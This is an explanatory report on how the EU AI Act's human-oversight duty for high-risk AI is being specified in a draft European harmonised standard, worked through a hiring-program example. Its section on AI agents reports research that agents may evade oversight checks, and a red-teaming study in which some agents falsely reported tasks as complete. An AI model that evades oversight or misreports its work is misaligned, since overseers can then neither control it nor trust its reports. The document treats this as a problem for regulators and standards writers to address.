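# Specifying human oversight of high-risk AI in European harmonised standards

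## How the AI Act's oversight duty becomes a technical standard

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which fall into categories the legislators listed because they can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 requires whoever develops such a system to build it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The article fits on a page, and the legislators relied on technical standards for most of the detail. The European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, write these standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Their draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3:2026, went out for public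 comment in the summer of 2026.

### Who owes what

For example, a software company might sell a supermarket chain a program that ranks applications for shop jobs. The program is high-risk because employment is one of the areas listed in Annex III of the Act. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the list also includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Annex I adds a second high-risk category, AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices. The software company is the provider, which develops the system and places it on the market under its own name. The supermarket chain is the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. A chain that wrote its own ranking program would be both. The recruiter whom the chain assigns to monitor the rankings is the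 overseer.

Article 14 places the duty on the software company and sets it out in four general paragraphs, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as they stood on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, with suitable interface tools, for as long as it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Under this paragraph, oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. In the hiring case, one such risk might be that a reasonably accurate program ranks a good candidate far too low.

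Paragraph 3 covers oversight measures, the technical or organisational arrangements that let an overseer notice a problem and act on it. These must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system where technically feasible, such as a screen that shows a recruiter why a candidate scored low. It can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications. The provider may use "either one or both" types, so, read literally, the paragraph could let a company leave every measure to its customer, provided it had identified them beforehand.

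Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that the overseer can:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect anomalies and unexpected performance (the recruiter would need to know, say, that the program handles foreign diplomas badly);
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely, or rely too much, on what an automated system puts out;
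- interpret the output correctly, which for a score of 82 starts with whether it is a percentage, a rank or a probability;
- decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation, or halt it in a safe state through a stop button or something similar.

All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate". For a ranking program the stop button does very little, since the applications can simply wait, while for an AI-controlled machine next to a worker it may be the ability that counts most. The qualifier also leaves the provider to judge how much of each ability its product needs. And the verb is "enabled". A provider can meet paragraph 4 with a system on which a recruiter could override any ranking, even if no recruiter ever does. (Paragraph 5 adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification.)

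The supermarket chain, as the deployer, has a much shorter duty. Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 26 also requires them to follow the provider's instructions for use, through which the provider passes on any oversight measures it leaves to them. They remain free to organise their own staff and resources. Oversight of the hiring program therefore depends on both companies. It can fail because the chain assigns it to a temp with no authority to use the override function, or because the software company never explained the scores that a recruiter has to interpret.

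### From a Commission request to a legal presumption

A harmonised standard is a voluntary European technical standard that sets out legal requirements in more detail. Developing one takes several steps, the last of which gives software companies a reason to care about it.

1. **Request.** The Commission adopts a formal decision that lists the standards it wants and the legal requirements they should cover. CEN and CENELEC can accept or refuse.
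2. **Drafting.** The work on AI belongs to a joint technical committee, JTC 21, which the two bodies set up in June 2021. According to the European Commission, experts from industry, society and academia join through their national standards bodies, and Commission officials attend the meetings as counsellors without drafting anything themselves.
3. **Public enquiry.** National standards bodies in the 34 member countries, several of them outside the EU, publish the draft and collect comments. Any stakeholder in a member country may comment, including those who do not belong to the national body, as the European Trade Union Confederation explains in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).
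4. **Vote.** JTC 21 works through the comments, and the national members vote on the result. CEN's rules allow the committee to skip a separate final vote if the draft won enough support during the enquiry.
5. **Assessment.** The Commission checks whether the finished standard satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover.
6. **Citation.** If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

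Once a standard is cited, it carries a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat a system built to it as meeting the legal requirements it covers unless they prove otherwise. Providers may choose not to apply the standard, but they must then show by their own means that their oversight is effective. The incentive to apply standards is stronger for some products. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessor if they apply harmonised standards. Under the 2026 amendment of the Act, manufacturers keep that option only if the standards they apply (or equivalent Commission specifications) cover all the high-risk requirements, including oversight.

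The reach of the presumption of conformity depends on an annex to the standard. Under the Commission's current request, every harmonised standard must contain an Annex Z that links its clauses and sub-clauses to the provisions of the Act they support, separates the clauses a user needs for compliance from those it does not, and names any applicable requirement that the standard covers only in part or not at all. If the standard defines a term differently from the Act, the annex must also state that the Act's definition prevails. In the draft oversight standard this is Annex ZA. The table of contents that DIN, the German standards body, published with *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the annex as a single page with one table of correspondences and classes it as "informative", meaning that it places no demand on the user. The annex still has considerable legal weight, because a provider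 who follows every clause gains no presumption on a point that the table leaves out.

The Commission asked for standards on Articles 9 to 15, which govern the system, and on Articles 17 and 43, which concern the provider's quality management and conformity assessment. It did not ask for one on Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties. A cited oversight standard would therefore give the software company a presumption of conformity for its program, but would give the supermarket chain none for its choice of recruiter. This fits DIN's summary of the draft's scope, which describes the text as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

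### Two requests and several missed dates

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of April 2025. By September 2024 CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays. On 23 June 2025 the Commission therefore replaced the request with its *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), which follows the final text of the Act. The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, and the committee missed it too. The new decision expires on 28 February 2027. Standards catalogues list it as an amendment ("Amd 1" to the original mandate in iTeh's *M/613*), but in law it repeals and replaces the 2023 decision.

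Under the general requirements of the 2025 request, the standards must include, where applicable, methods for verification and testing, "objectively verifiable criteria", and workable methods for assessing compliance, so an assessor should be able to examine the hiring program and establish whether it passes. The part on human oversight has only two sentences, which in substance require the specifications to cover all elements of Article 14 comprehensively. For accuracy, by contrast, the Commission spelled out that providers must select, declare and reliably measure metrics. The general part also refers to sector-specific requirements in the human oversight section, but that section contains none, and the reference looks like a leftover from an earlier version. The drafters of the oversight standard therefore have to produce verifiable criteria with almost no indication of what to verify.

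The standards must also reflect the "state of the art", which the Commission defines as accepted good practice based on consolidated findings. This need not include research that is still experimental. The committee therefore has grounds to be cautious about new results on how people behave when they supervise machines, but not to ignore settled ones.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

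### One text becomes three

Oversight did not begin with a document of its own. As late as August 2025, the catalogue of the Serbian standards institute, which takes over European drafts unchanged, listed a single planned text under the title "Logging, transparency and human oversight", in ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025). Logging is the automatic recording of events while a system runs. Transparency here means the information that a provider gives its deployers. By March 2026 logging had gone, and a new Part 3 in ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covered "Transparency and human oversight". Logging kept the number of Part 1, whose enquiry opened on 28 May 2026 according to iTeh's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Then transparency split off as well, and Part 3 became "Human oversight" alone. (Part 2, on accuracy and robustness, was always separate.)

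Splitting the requirements into parts leaves more room to cover oversight but makes them harder to follow. A recruiter needs the provider's information to interpret a score and logs to reconstruct what happened in a week when things went wrong, so a software company that wants to understand all the requirements will have to read the parts together. The Commission foresaw this problem and asked CEN and CENELEC to treat the standards as one system.

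Working group 4 of JTC 21 ("foundational and societal aspects") drafted Part 3. BSI, the British standards body, issued its version, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment on 30 July 2026. DIN published the German version on 7 August, took comments until 7 October, and sells the draft from €105.20. Whether the public should have to pay for texts with this much legal effect is disputed. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in the disclosure of harmonised standards, and the Commission noted in its 2025 request that people may ask for access to the AI ones. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 for more transparency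 about how the AI standards are developed.

### Where the draft stands, and the new dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the legislators postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and gave the delayed standards as one of the main reasons. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems such as the hiring program, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. The amendment leaves the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. It also confirms that if the software company has sold the program before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. For machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery regulation, to apply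 by 2 August 2028. Until that regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those made for the AI Act.

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only standard to have completed the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A week later, *AI Act* (2025), a timeline kept up to date by the European Parliament's research service, listed all the other standards as still in development, including the one on oversight. The enquiry on the oversight standard has closed, but the committee still has comments to resolve. It remains a draft in early December 2026, so the target of the last quarter of 2026 now looks unachievable.

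The catalogue entry for Part 1 gives a forecast publication date of 30 May 2027, a year after its enquiry opened. If Part 3 took as long, it would be published around August 2027. Assessment and citation took three months for EN 18286, and at that pace the presumption of conformity would take effect roughly a few weeks before the hiring program has to comply. The committee may well be faster. But the Commission's request expires in February 2027, and EU law defines a harmonised standard as one made on the basis of such a request. If Part 3 were published after February, the Commission would presumably have to extend the request or issue a new one.

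### What the drafters have to decide

The comments that JTC 21 is now working through concern points the legislators left open. Nobody has defined the "competence" that Article 26(2) requires, and Article 14 describes the overseer only as a person assigned the task. The drafters therefore need to decide what the software company should assume about the recruiter who oversees its system, and what it must tell the chain about whom to choose.

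Standards writers also have to decide how providers should handle automation bias. Article 14 requires only that the overseer be able to remain aware of it. A warning on the login screen might satisfy that wording, and an assessor could easily verify that the warning was there. But that check wouldn't show whether a recruiter reviewing the two-hundredth application of the day still disagrees with the program when it is wrong.

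The hardest gap to fill is the meaning of "effectively". The legislators gave no number, test or point of comparison for it, and the Commission then asked for criteria that an assessor can check. The standard therefore has to define when oversight is good enough, or at least how a provider can find out.

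## Choosing and building oversight measures

To design adequate oversight, the software company has to choose the points at which a recruiter looks at the rankings and make sure the recruiter can still do something about a bad one. The draft oversight standard sets an order for this work, according to the contents list that DIN published. The provider identifies risk scenarios, fixes the time available to react, selects and documents measures, deals with overload and conflict, and reviews the assignment of overseers. The headings show which topics a provider must cover but not the thresholds, if there are any.

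### From a risk scenario to a reaction time

These steps come under the heading "Risk-management integration", so the choice of a measure starts from a specific risk. In the companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and providers must identify the scenarios in which harm could occur. In its guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, describes a scenario in which a smart insulin pump has a physical fault and misreads the patient's blood values. The AI system proposes the wrong dose, no doctor checks it, and the patient injects it. A doctor's check can prevent this harm, but only if it comes before the injection.

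In the hiring case, the program might undervalue a foreign diploma and put a qualified applicant near the bottom of the list. The recruiter reads only the top fifty, and the program emails the applicant a rejection at eight in the evening. If the instructions for use tell recruiters to read further down, stopping at fifty is misuse. It still belongs in the scenario, because the risk-management draft covers any misuse that can result from foreseeable human behaviour, intentional or not.

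(The two drafts do not fit together yet. CEN-CENELEC released the risk-management draft in May 2026 with a reference to Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework under an old title that includes human oversight, although oversight had already moved to Part 3.)

The time available to react runs from when a person could first notice the problem to when stepping in no longer helps. In that time the overseer has to see the signal, understand it, decide and act, and the system has to carry out the instruction. If a recruitment program finishes its ranking at four o'clock and sends rejections at eight, a recruiter who goes home at five has only one hour to react. The provider can often change the deadline more easily than it can speed up the person. For example, holding rejections for two working days would cause a supermarket chain very little trouble. With a machine that moves next to a worker,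 the provider has no such choice, because there may be only half a second to react.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that an ordinary log cannot establish afterwards whether a human was able to intervene. The log shows that the email went out at eight, but not whether somebody had the authority to stop it at that point and a usable period in which to do so. Janssen derives this from definitions and has planned an experiment with three expert panels, but had reported no results by July 2026. Whatever the experiment finds, the program can easily record when the alert appeared, who on duty could hold the email, and until when.

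### Three kinds of measure

The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In retrospective review, a person checks the system on a schedule. In alert-triggered intervention, a person steps in response to a signal, and in continuous monitoring, a person is already watching.

Retrospective review suits harm that can still be undone. A recruiter might read a sample of rejected applications every Friday and reopen any that the program misjudged, but this works only while the job is vacant. The review can also miss errors if the sample is too small. If 2 per cent of rejections are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of containing none of them. A sample of 150 reduces that chance to about 5 per cent, but the recruiter still has to recognise any mistake the sample contains.

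Alert-triggered intervention suits systems that produce many outputs, only a few of which look doubtful, provided there is time to respond. The program might raise an alert whenever it processes a type of diploma that was rare in its data. But this catches only mistakes that software can recognise as possible mistakes. If the program undervalues a common diploma with high confidence, no alert prompts a recruiter to check. AESIA's insulin example offers a partial remedy, since both patients and the system can trigger alerts. Applicants could also trigger them if the rejection email explained how. Alerts can also fail when there are so many that nobody has time to read them.

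Continuous monitoring suits situations where harm develops quickly and without a sign that software could reliably detect, as when a robot arm works among people in a workshop. But in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring as the hardest supervisory task to do well over time, because attention drifts and anomalies start to look familiar. A reliable system makes this worse, since the person watching rarely sees anything go wrong.

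Most scenarios will need a combination of measures, and the provider has to document its choice. According to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a commentary from the German electrical engineering association, the Act already requires an assessment of the oversight measures in the technical documentation. For the diploma scenario, a useful entry might give the harm (a wrongful rejection), the time to react (two working days) and the measures (a hold on emails, an alert for rare diplomas and a weekly sample of 150). It might also state what the measures leave uncovered, which is the easiest item to omit and the one a deployer most needs to know. Here, that is mistakes about common diplomas that the sample misses.

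### Overload, conflict and changing assignments

Suppose the chain receives 7,000 applications on a busy day and the program ranks 70 of them badly. Its alert picks up 80 per cent of the bad rankings, which is 56. It also goes off for 5 per cent of the other 6,930, which adds 347 false alarms. The recruiters receive about 400 alerts, of which about one in seven is genuine, and 14 bad rankings raise no alert.

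If each alert takes three minutes to check, 400 alerts take 20 hours, so the chain needs at least three recruiters on eight-hour shifts. If each recruiter loses an hour to lunch and breaks, the three have 21 hours for 20 hours of work, and if one is sick, 120 alerts go unread that day. A single recruiter handling all 400 would have 72 seconds for each, without a break.

The daily total also doesn't show peaks. Three recruiters clear 60 alerts an hour. If 100 arrive between nine and ten because the chain has just advertised Christmas jobs, 40 are still waiting at ten, and the last of those will wait about another 40 minutes. That delay does no harm if the program holds rejections for two days, but if it sends them after 15 minutes, the measure fails for many applicants even though there are enough recruiters for the daily total. The provider therefore has to calculate workload and reaction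 time together.

Refineries and power stations have had this problem for decades. IEC 62682, an international standard on alarm systems in the process industries, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, set similar benchmarks. In normal operation, roughly one alarm per operator every ten minutes is acceptable, and roughly two is the most an operator can manage. Three recruiters sharing 400 alerts would each receive nearly three every ten minutes. The chain would need five recruiters to keep to two, and nine to keep to one. The comparison is rough, because a plant operator deals with alarms on top of running the plant, while these recruiters only check alerts. It fits better if they also interview candidates.

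The software company can reduce the workload by making the alert less sensitive. At a setting that picks up 60 per cent of the bad rankings and 2 per cent of the others, there would be about 180 alerts, or nine hours of work for two people. The chain would need one fewer recruiter, but the number of bad rankings that trigger no alert, and so go unchecked, would double from 14 to 28 a day.

The draft pairs overload with "conflict", which could cover several situations. Two recruiters may enter opposite decisions about the same applicant. The software can have a default for this, such as holding the rejection until a manager decides. A recruiter's duty to check alerts may also clash with a target to fill thirty vacancies by Friday. The software company can warn about that in its instructions, but only the chain can change the target.

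Assignments also go out of date. If alerts rise from 400 to 600 a shift, the work grows to 30 hours and three recruiters are no longer enough. A new version of the program could suddenly have the same effect. AESIA recommends special attention to training whenever a release changes the data or the model, which is also a sensible time to review the rota.

### What the provider may leave to the deployer

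The drafters seem to have limited what the provider may leave to the deployer more strictly than Article 14(3) does. DIN's contents list has a separate clause on measures for the deployer to carry out, with entries for conditions and documentation, "limitations on residual risk" (the risk that remains after control measures), and notifications.

Some measures can only come from the deployer. The software company cannot hire a second recruiter for the chain, draw up the rota or give anyone authority over hiring decisions. It can, however, build a hold on rejection emails once for all its customers. CEN-CENELEC's risk-management draft builds on product-safety practice, which generally favours removing a hazard by design over adding protection, and puts instructions to the user last. The draft also includes a hierarchy of risk controls.

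A numerical example shows why a limit on residual risk matters. Suppose the software company decides that its program may wrongly reject at most 1 per cent of qualified applicants. The program alone wrongly rejects 3 per cent, and the company expects a second recruiter at the chain to catch two out of every three mistakes. If the chain never appoints one, the figure stays at 3 per cent. The heading is compatible with both a strict limit and a looser one. Under a strict limit, the company would have to reach 1 per cent without counting on the chain. Under a looser one, it could count on the second recruiter if certain conditions held, such as a written commitment from the chain.

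The strict version would protect applicants better. The chain must follow the instructions for use, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the Act's duties on deployers to implement such measures as minimal. But the strict version would be expensive, and it might keep some useful products off the market even though a competent deployer could easily control their risks.

Either way, the 1 per cent is the company's own figure. CEN-CENELEC's risk-management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. Unless the oversight draft sets its own level, a provider with lenient criteria can leave more to its customers than a cautious one.

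Notifications have their own entry, probably because they pass from one company to the other. The program may send the right alert on time, but the chain's email system may deliver it to a shared mailbox that nobody opens on Saturdays. To prevent this, the provider would have to specify what the alert contains, how fast it must arrive and what happens if nobody responds. For example, an unanswered alert could automatically extend the hold on the rejection.

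### Disregard, override, reverse, stop

The text of Article 14(4) reproduced by the European Commission does not define "disregard", "override", "reverse" or "safe state". The draft has a sub-clause for each term, and in their ordinary meaning the terms require quite different engineering.

| Function | In the hiring program | What the provider has to build |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | The program scores an applicant 41 out of 100. The recruiter ignores the score and decides from the file. | A way to complete the case without the score |
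| Override | The recruiter replaces the program's "reject" with "invite". | An input that takes precedence in every later step, including the interview calendar |
| Reverse | The rejection has already gone out. The recruiter withdraws it and reopens the application. | A stored copy of the earlier state, and a list of everything the output set in motion |
| Safe state | The program is misjudging whole groups of applicants. The recruiter stops it, and applications wait for people to read them. | A stop control, and a condition in which stopping does no harm |

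Disregarding an output leaves it in the system. The score of 41 may reappear when the same person applies for another job, so a recruiter who thinks the score is wrong should override it. Reversal depends on more than the software. The program can reopen an application, but it cannot take back an email that has been sent, and reopening achieves nothing if someone else already has the job. A provider that relies on reversal therefore has to know how long an output stays reversible, because this limits the reaction time.

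The safe state needs the most thought, because stopping is dangerous in some processes. A queue is enough for the hiring program. A diabetic patient whose pump stops may be in danger within hours, so a fixed dose that a doctor set earlier is probably a better safe state for the pump. AESIA wants every system to have a means of immediate deactivation and a continuity plan that lets the underlying process recover. It also recommends recording both what the system proposed or did and the person's final decision. Without both records, nobody could later count the overrides.

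Article 14(4) also requires that overseers can decide not to use the system in a particular situation. No heading in the draft matches this requirement, although the general sub-clause or the one on disregarding output may cover it. For a provider, disregarding output and not using the system differ in practice, because a recruiter who ignores a score has already seen it, while one who doesn't use the program opens the file without any score on the screen.

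### How the Spanish and international guidance compares

AESIA's guide came out of a Spanish pilot in which companies and the authorities worked together on compliance. The guide is dated 10 December 2025 and is meant to help companies until the harmonised standards arrive, but it has no legal force. AESIA sorts oversight measures by how much autonomy the system has, whereas the European drafters sort them by what prompts a person to get involved. With a "human in the loop", a person intervenes in every action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", the system acts and a person can reverse the action afterwards. A "human in command" sits above both and bears final responsibility in every case.

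For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop, even when the volume is high, and advises against the on-the-loop arrangement because harm to fundamental rights can be difficult to reverse. Following this advice for the 7,000 applications would be very demanding. At three minutes each, they would take 350 hours and require 44 recruiters instead of three. If the chain kept its three recruiters and told them to sign off on every application, they would have about twelve seconds for each, which would allow hardly any oversight even with a human in the loop.

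AESIA's examples avoid this difficulty because the decisions in them can wait. An official confirms each family's aid payment, and a doctor confirms each insulin dose before the patient refills the pump. A pump that adjusts its dose every few minutes could not work this way. The three categories in the European draft are easier to apply to such a device, but the draft's headings include approval before each output takes effect only in the part on remote biometric identification. The drafters may have treated approval as a form of review. If they did not, a provider that follows AESIA's advice will find no category for its main measure.

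The two texts also divide the work between provider and deployer differently. AESIA leaves the level of autonomy to the deployer and has the provider build the mechanisms for each level. The chain could then switch the program from "recruiter confirms" to "automatic", even though the software company had assumed confirmation in its risk analysis. A limit on residual risk would be of little use unless the provider could rule out such settings. AESIA is more specific than Article 14 in suggesting a "forced error" mode, for test environments only, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether staff notice.

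The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It covers human control and monitoring throughout an AI system's life and extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, an earlier specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. Work began in August 2023, and a twelve-week ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025. At the end of May 2026, the text was still listed in Germany as a draft.

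It is guidance, so a provider that follows its recommendations gains no presumption of conformity. However, it applies to all types of organisation, while the European draft is primarily for those that place systems on the market. The supermarket chain may therefore find more in the guidance about its own role.

### When nobody can intervene in time

The draft has a sub-clause headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". Some systems act faster than any person can. A program that disconnects part of an electricity grid to prevent a collapse may have only a fraction of a second to act, and waiting for a person to press a confirmation button would defeat its purpose. This is difficult for the drafters because Article 14 has no general exemption for such systems. The phrase "when technically feasible" applies to measures that the provider builds in, and "as appropriate and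 proportionate" applies to the overseer's abilities, but neither phrase qualifies the basic requirement that people can effectively oversee the system.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that, outside biometric identification, the Act lets a system act without prior human intervention if the provider's risk assessment shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. For the grid program, people could set limits in advance on what it may disconnect, an independent device could enforce those limits, and engineers could review each disconnection and reconnect customers afterwards. If the remaining risk were still too high, the provider would have to slow the system down, narrow its use or keep it off the market.

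The sub-clause could become a loophole if "infeasible" were read as "expensive". Employing 44 recruiters is expensive, but people can read job applications, and the rejections can wait. A provider can also create the infeasibility itself, for example by designing the program to send each rejection as soon as it calculates a score. An assessor would need to ask whether the task requires that speed or the provider chose it.

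### Why AI agents strain Article 14

An AI agent plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software, such as email or a calendar, with little human involvement between steps. Nannini and colleagues explain that the Act has no separate category for agents, so the ordinary rules apply. In recruitment, agents screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews, chat with applicants and draft rejection emails, all of which falls into a high-risk category. No heading in the draft oversight standard mentions agents.

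The abilities in Article 14(4) are easiest to exercise when a system produces an output and then waits. *Regulating AI Agents* mainly criticises the paragraph for presupposing a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in public authorities, where oversight consists of occasional approvals within separate compliance units, while an agent works continuously and across departments. Baum and colleagues explain that checking every action removes the autonomy for which the deployer acquired the agent, while checking only overall patterns means that some harm will be visible only after it has happened.

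Irreversible actions make the timing harder still. Nannini and colleagues give as examples emails to third parties, payments, changes to live databases and the release of software. They argue that where such an action leaves an unacceptable risk, review afterwards is not enough, and the system needs confirmation prompts, undo functions where possible, and limits that the deployer can adjust. To keep the prompts from stopping all work, they suggest that the software track which planned steps depend on the one awaiting confirmation and continue with the others. A hiring agent could hold one applicant's rejection and go on scheduling interviews with the rest. This would reduce the delay but not the number of prompts. They also acknowledge that no existing infrastructure matches each individual action to the right level of human authority, which they think Article 14 requires.

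Unlike a ranking program that merely makes mistakes, agents may also evade oversight. Nannini and colleagues explain that language models learn from text containing many examples of people and organisations avoiding supervision, and that later training by trial and error may have rewarded them for getting around a check. An instruction in the prompt therefore cannot guarantee compliance, and the limits have to be enforced outside the model. The chain's email server, for instance, could refuse to send any rejection that lacks a recruiter's confirmation, whatever the agent generates. The agent's own reports are also weak evidence. In a red-teaming study that Baum and colleagues cite, some agents reported tasks as complete when the underlying system showed that they were not, so an overseer relying on the agent's summary would have seen nothing wrong.

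Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The July 2026 postponement gives providers of hiring agents until December 2027 to solve this problem, but Nannini and colleagues point out that a standard could draw on hardly any validated methods for evaluating agents.

### Moving oversight ahead of the action

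Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the human work to before the agent acts. They start from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's classic account of supervision, which divides the job into planning a task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. Because agents make monitoring and intervening harder, they place more emphasis on preparation and on learning from the result.

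In their example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. Each time the agent declines a student's request for a meeting, it has a decent reason, such as a slot already taken. Over a week, the refusals fall mostly on students because they tend to ask at short notice. The head would never have approved this pattern but could not see it from any single refusal.

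Under the proposal, the head of the group writes a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It has four kinds of content:

- the purposes of the work, and their order of priority when they conflict;
- the limits on what the agent may do, and with which data and people;
- the considerations it should weigh where the rules give no answer, such as the importance of supervising students;
- the triggers that make it hand a matter back to a person, such as high uncertainty or a suspicious pattern.

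The agent then works within the agenda, and technical barriers enforce part of it. Afterwards the head of the group inspects the pattern of actions, revises the agenda and starts the next round. For the hiring agent, an agenda might forbid rejections based on a diploma alone, and halt the agent when its rejection rate for applicants who trained abroad exceeds a set level. Humans still intervene during the run, but the agenda determines when.

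The paper argues that this is compatible with Article 14. Inspecting the agent's actions against the agenda corresponds to monitoring, an agenda that states its reasons helps overseers interpret outputs, and the ability to revise it, together with the technical barriers, supports overriding and stopping the agent. The mapping omits automation bias, which matters because someone who wrote the agenda and reads a tidy weekly report is likely to trust the agent too much. Article 14 also applies to the period when the system is in use, and the paper treats the preparation of each task as part of that period. This seems reasonable as long as somebody does inspect and revise the agenda, since rules that the chain wrote once and never looked at again would amount to a configuration setting.

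Baum and colleagues raise several objections to their own framework. Agendas and inspection records can become paperwork that satisfies an auditor and changes nothing, and they concede that the framework makes this easier to identify but cannot prevent it. A person without time and support will fail at the work even if the technology is sound, and the people whom the agent affects need the standing and the means to challenge it. No agenda anticipates everything, so some problems will be discovered only after students have lost their meetings. Baum and colleagues respond that the head of the group must explain and justify what happened even without being at fault. This is a real gain in accountability, but it does not restore the meetings those students lost.

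A bigger problem for the AI Act is that the framework covers only one person supervising one or more agents. It leaves out cases where several people share the oversight or an institution is in charge, and most deployers of high-risk systems are institutions. At the supermarket chain, the personnel department might write the agenda, the legal department amend it, and a recruiter inspect the results. The framework's account of who must answer for harm does not yet cover that arrangement.

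Writing an agenda might also change the chain's legal position. Article 14 binds the provider, but the agenda would mostly come from the deployer. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. Baum and colleagues regard it as an open question whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification. If it did, a chain that took oversight seriously enough to write its own agenda would have more legal duties than one that accepted the default settings. Baum and colleagues suggest that providers might supply default agendas, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

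They also think current agents probably do not meet the technical conditions for their proposal, and they would rather postpone high-risk deployments than relax those conditions. Even if an agent met them, people would still have to handle the cases it hands back. If it returned 400 cases a shift to the chain, at three minutes each, handling them would again take 20 hours of work.

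## Who counts as a competent overseer

Three recruiters can clear 20 hours of alerts in a day, but this helps applicants only if the recruiters recognise a bad ranking. That depends on whom the supermarket chain assigns. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, but the Act defines none of these terms.

The European Parliament wanted a stricter rule. Griesel and Matschak (2025) compare the drafts in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* and report that Parliament asked for overseers who were competent, "properly qualified and trained", and equipped with the necessary resources. The negotiators replaced "qualified" and "resources" with "authority" and "support". An inspector can check a qualification by asking for a diploma, but the terms in the final text are harder to check.

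### The four terms in a hiring office

To oversee the hiring program competently, a recruiter has to know at least the job and the system, including what goes into it. Someone who has never hired a baker can't tell whether a score of 41 for an applicant with a foreign bakery diploma is a mistake. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that Article 14(4) covers interpretation of the output but never mentions the input, which can matter just as much. For example, a recruiter who knows that the program reads only the first two pages of a CV will open the longer ones.

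The third part is discrimination law. Suppose the program marks down applicants with a gap of more than a year in their CV. A recruiter who knows shop work and the software but not the law may find this sensible, and not notice that the rule mostly affects women returning from parental leave and may be indirect discrimination unless the chain can justify it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect the necessary skills to vary by use. People who supervise autonomous vehicles need to stay vigilant for long periods, while those who oversee hiring or credit scoring may need training in ethical reasoning.

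Article 26(2) lists both the training the chain provides and the competence the recruiter has afterwards, so a certificate from a half-day course should not be enough on its own. Read literally, it also excludes a gifted recruiter whom nobody has trained. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who met system errors during training became better at spotting them later, so a course on the hiring program should show rankings that went wrong as well as explain how to use the program.

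Authority means that a recruiter's "invite" stands even if the store manager prefers the program's "reject". A recruiter can formally have this power and still be reluctant to use it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after every override may leave a doubtful output unchanged because they lack a good explanation for changing it. Requiring a written reason only for disagreeing with the program therefore makes agreeing easier.

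Support presumably includes enough time per case, a colleague to consult, and access to a lawyer or the software company's help desk. Griesel and Matschak find it unsettled how many qualified people a deployer needs and whether it may assign oversight to a third party. If the chain hired an agency to check the rankings, the agency's staff might know discrimination law better than the chain's recruiters but would probably know less about its bakeries. They would also have no say over whom the chain hires unless the contract gave them one.

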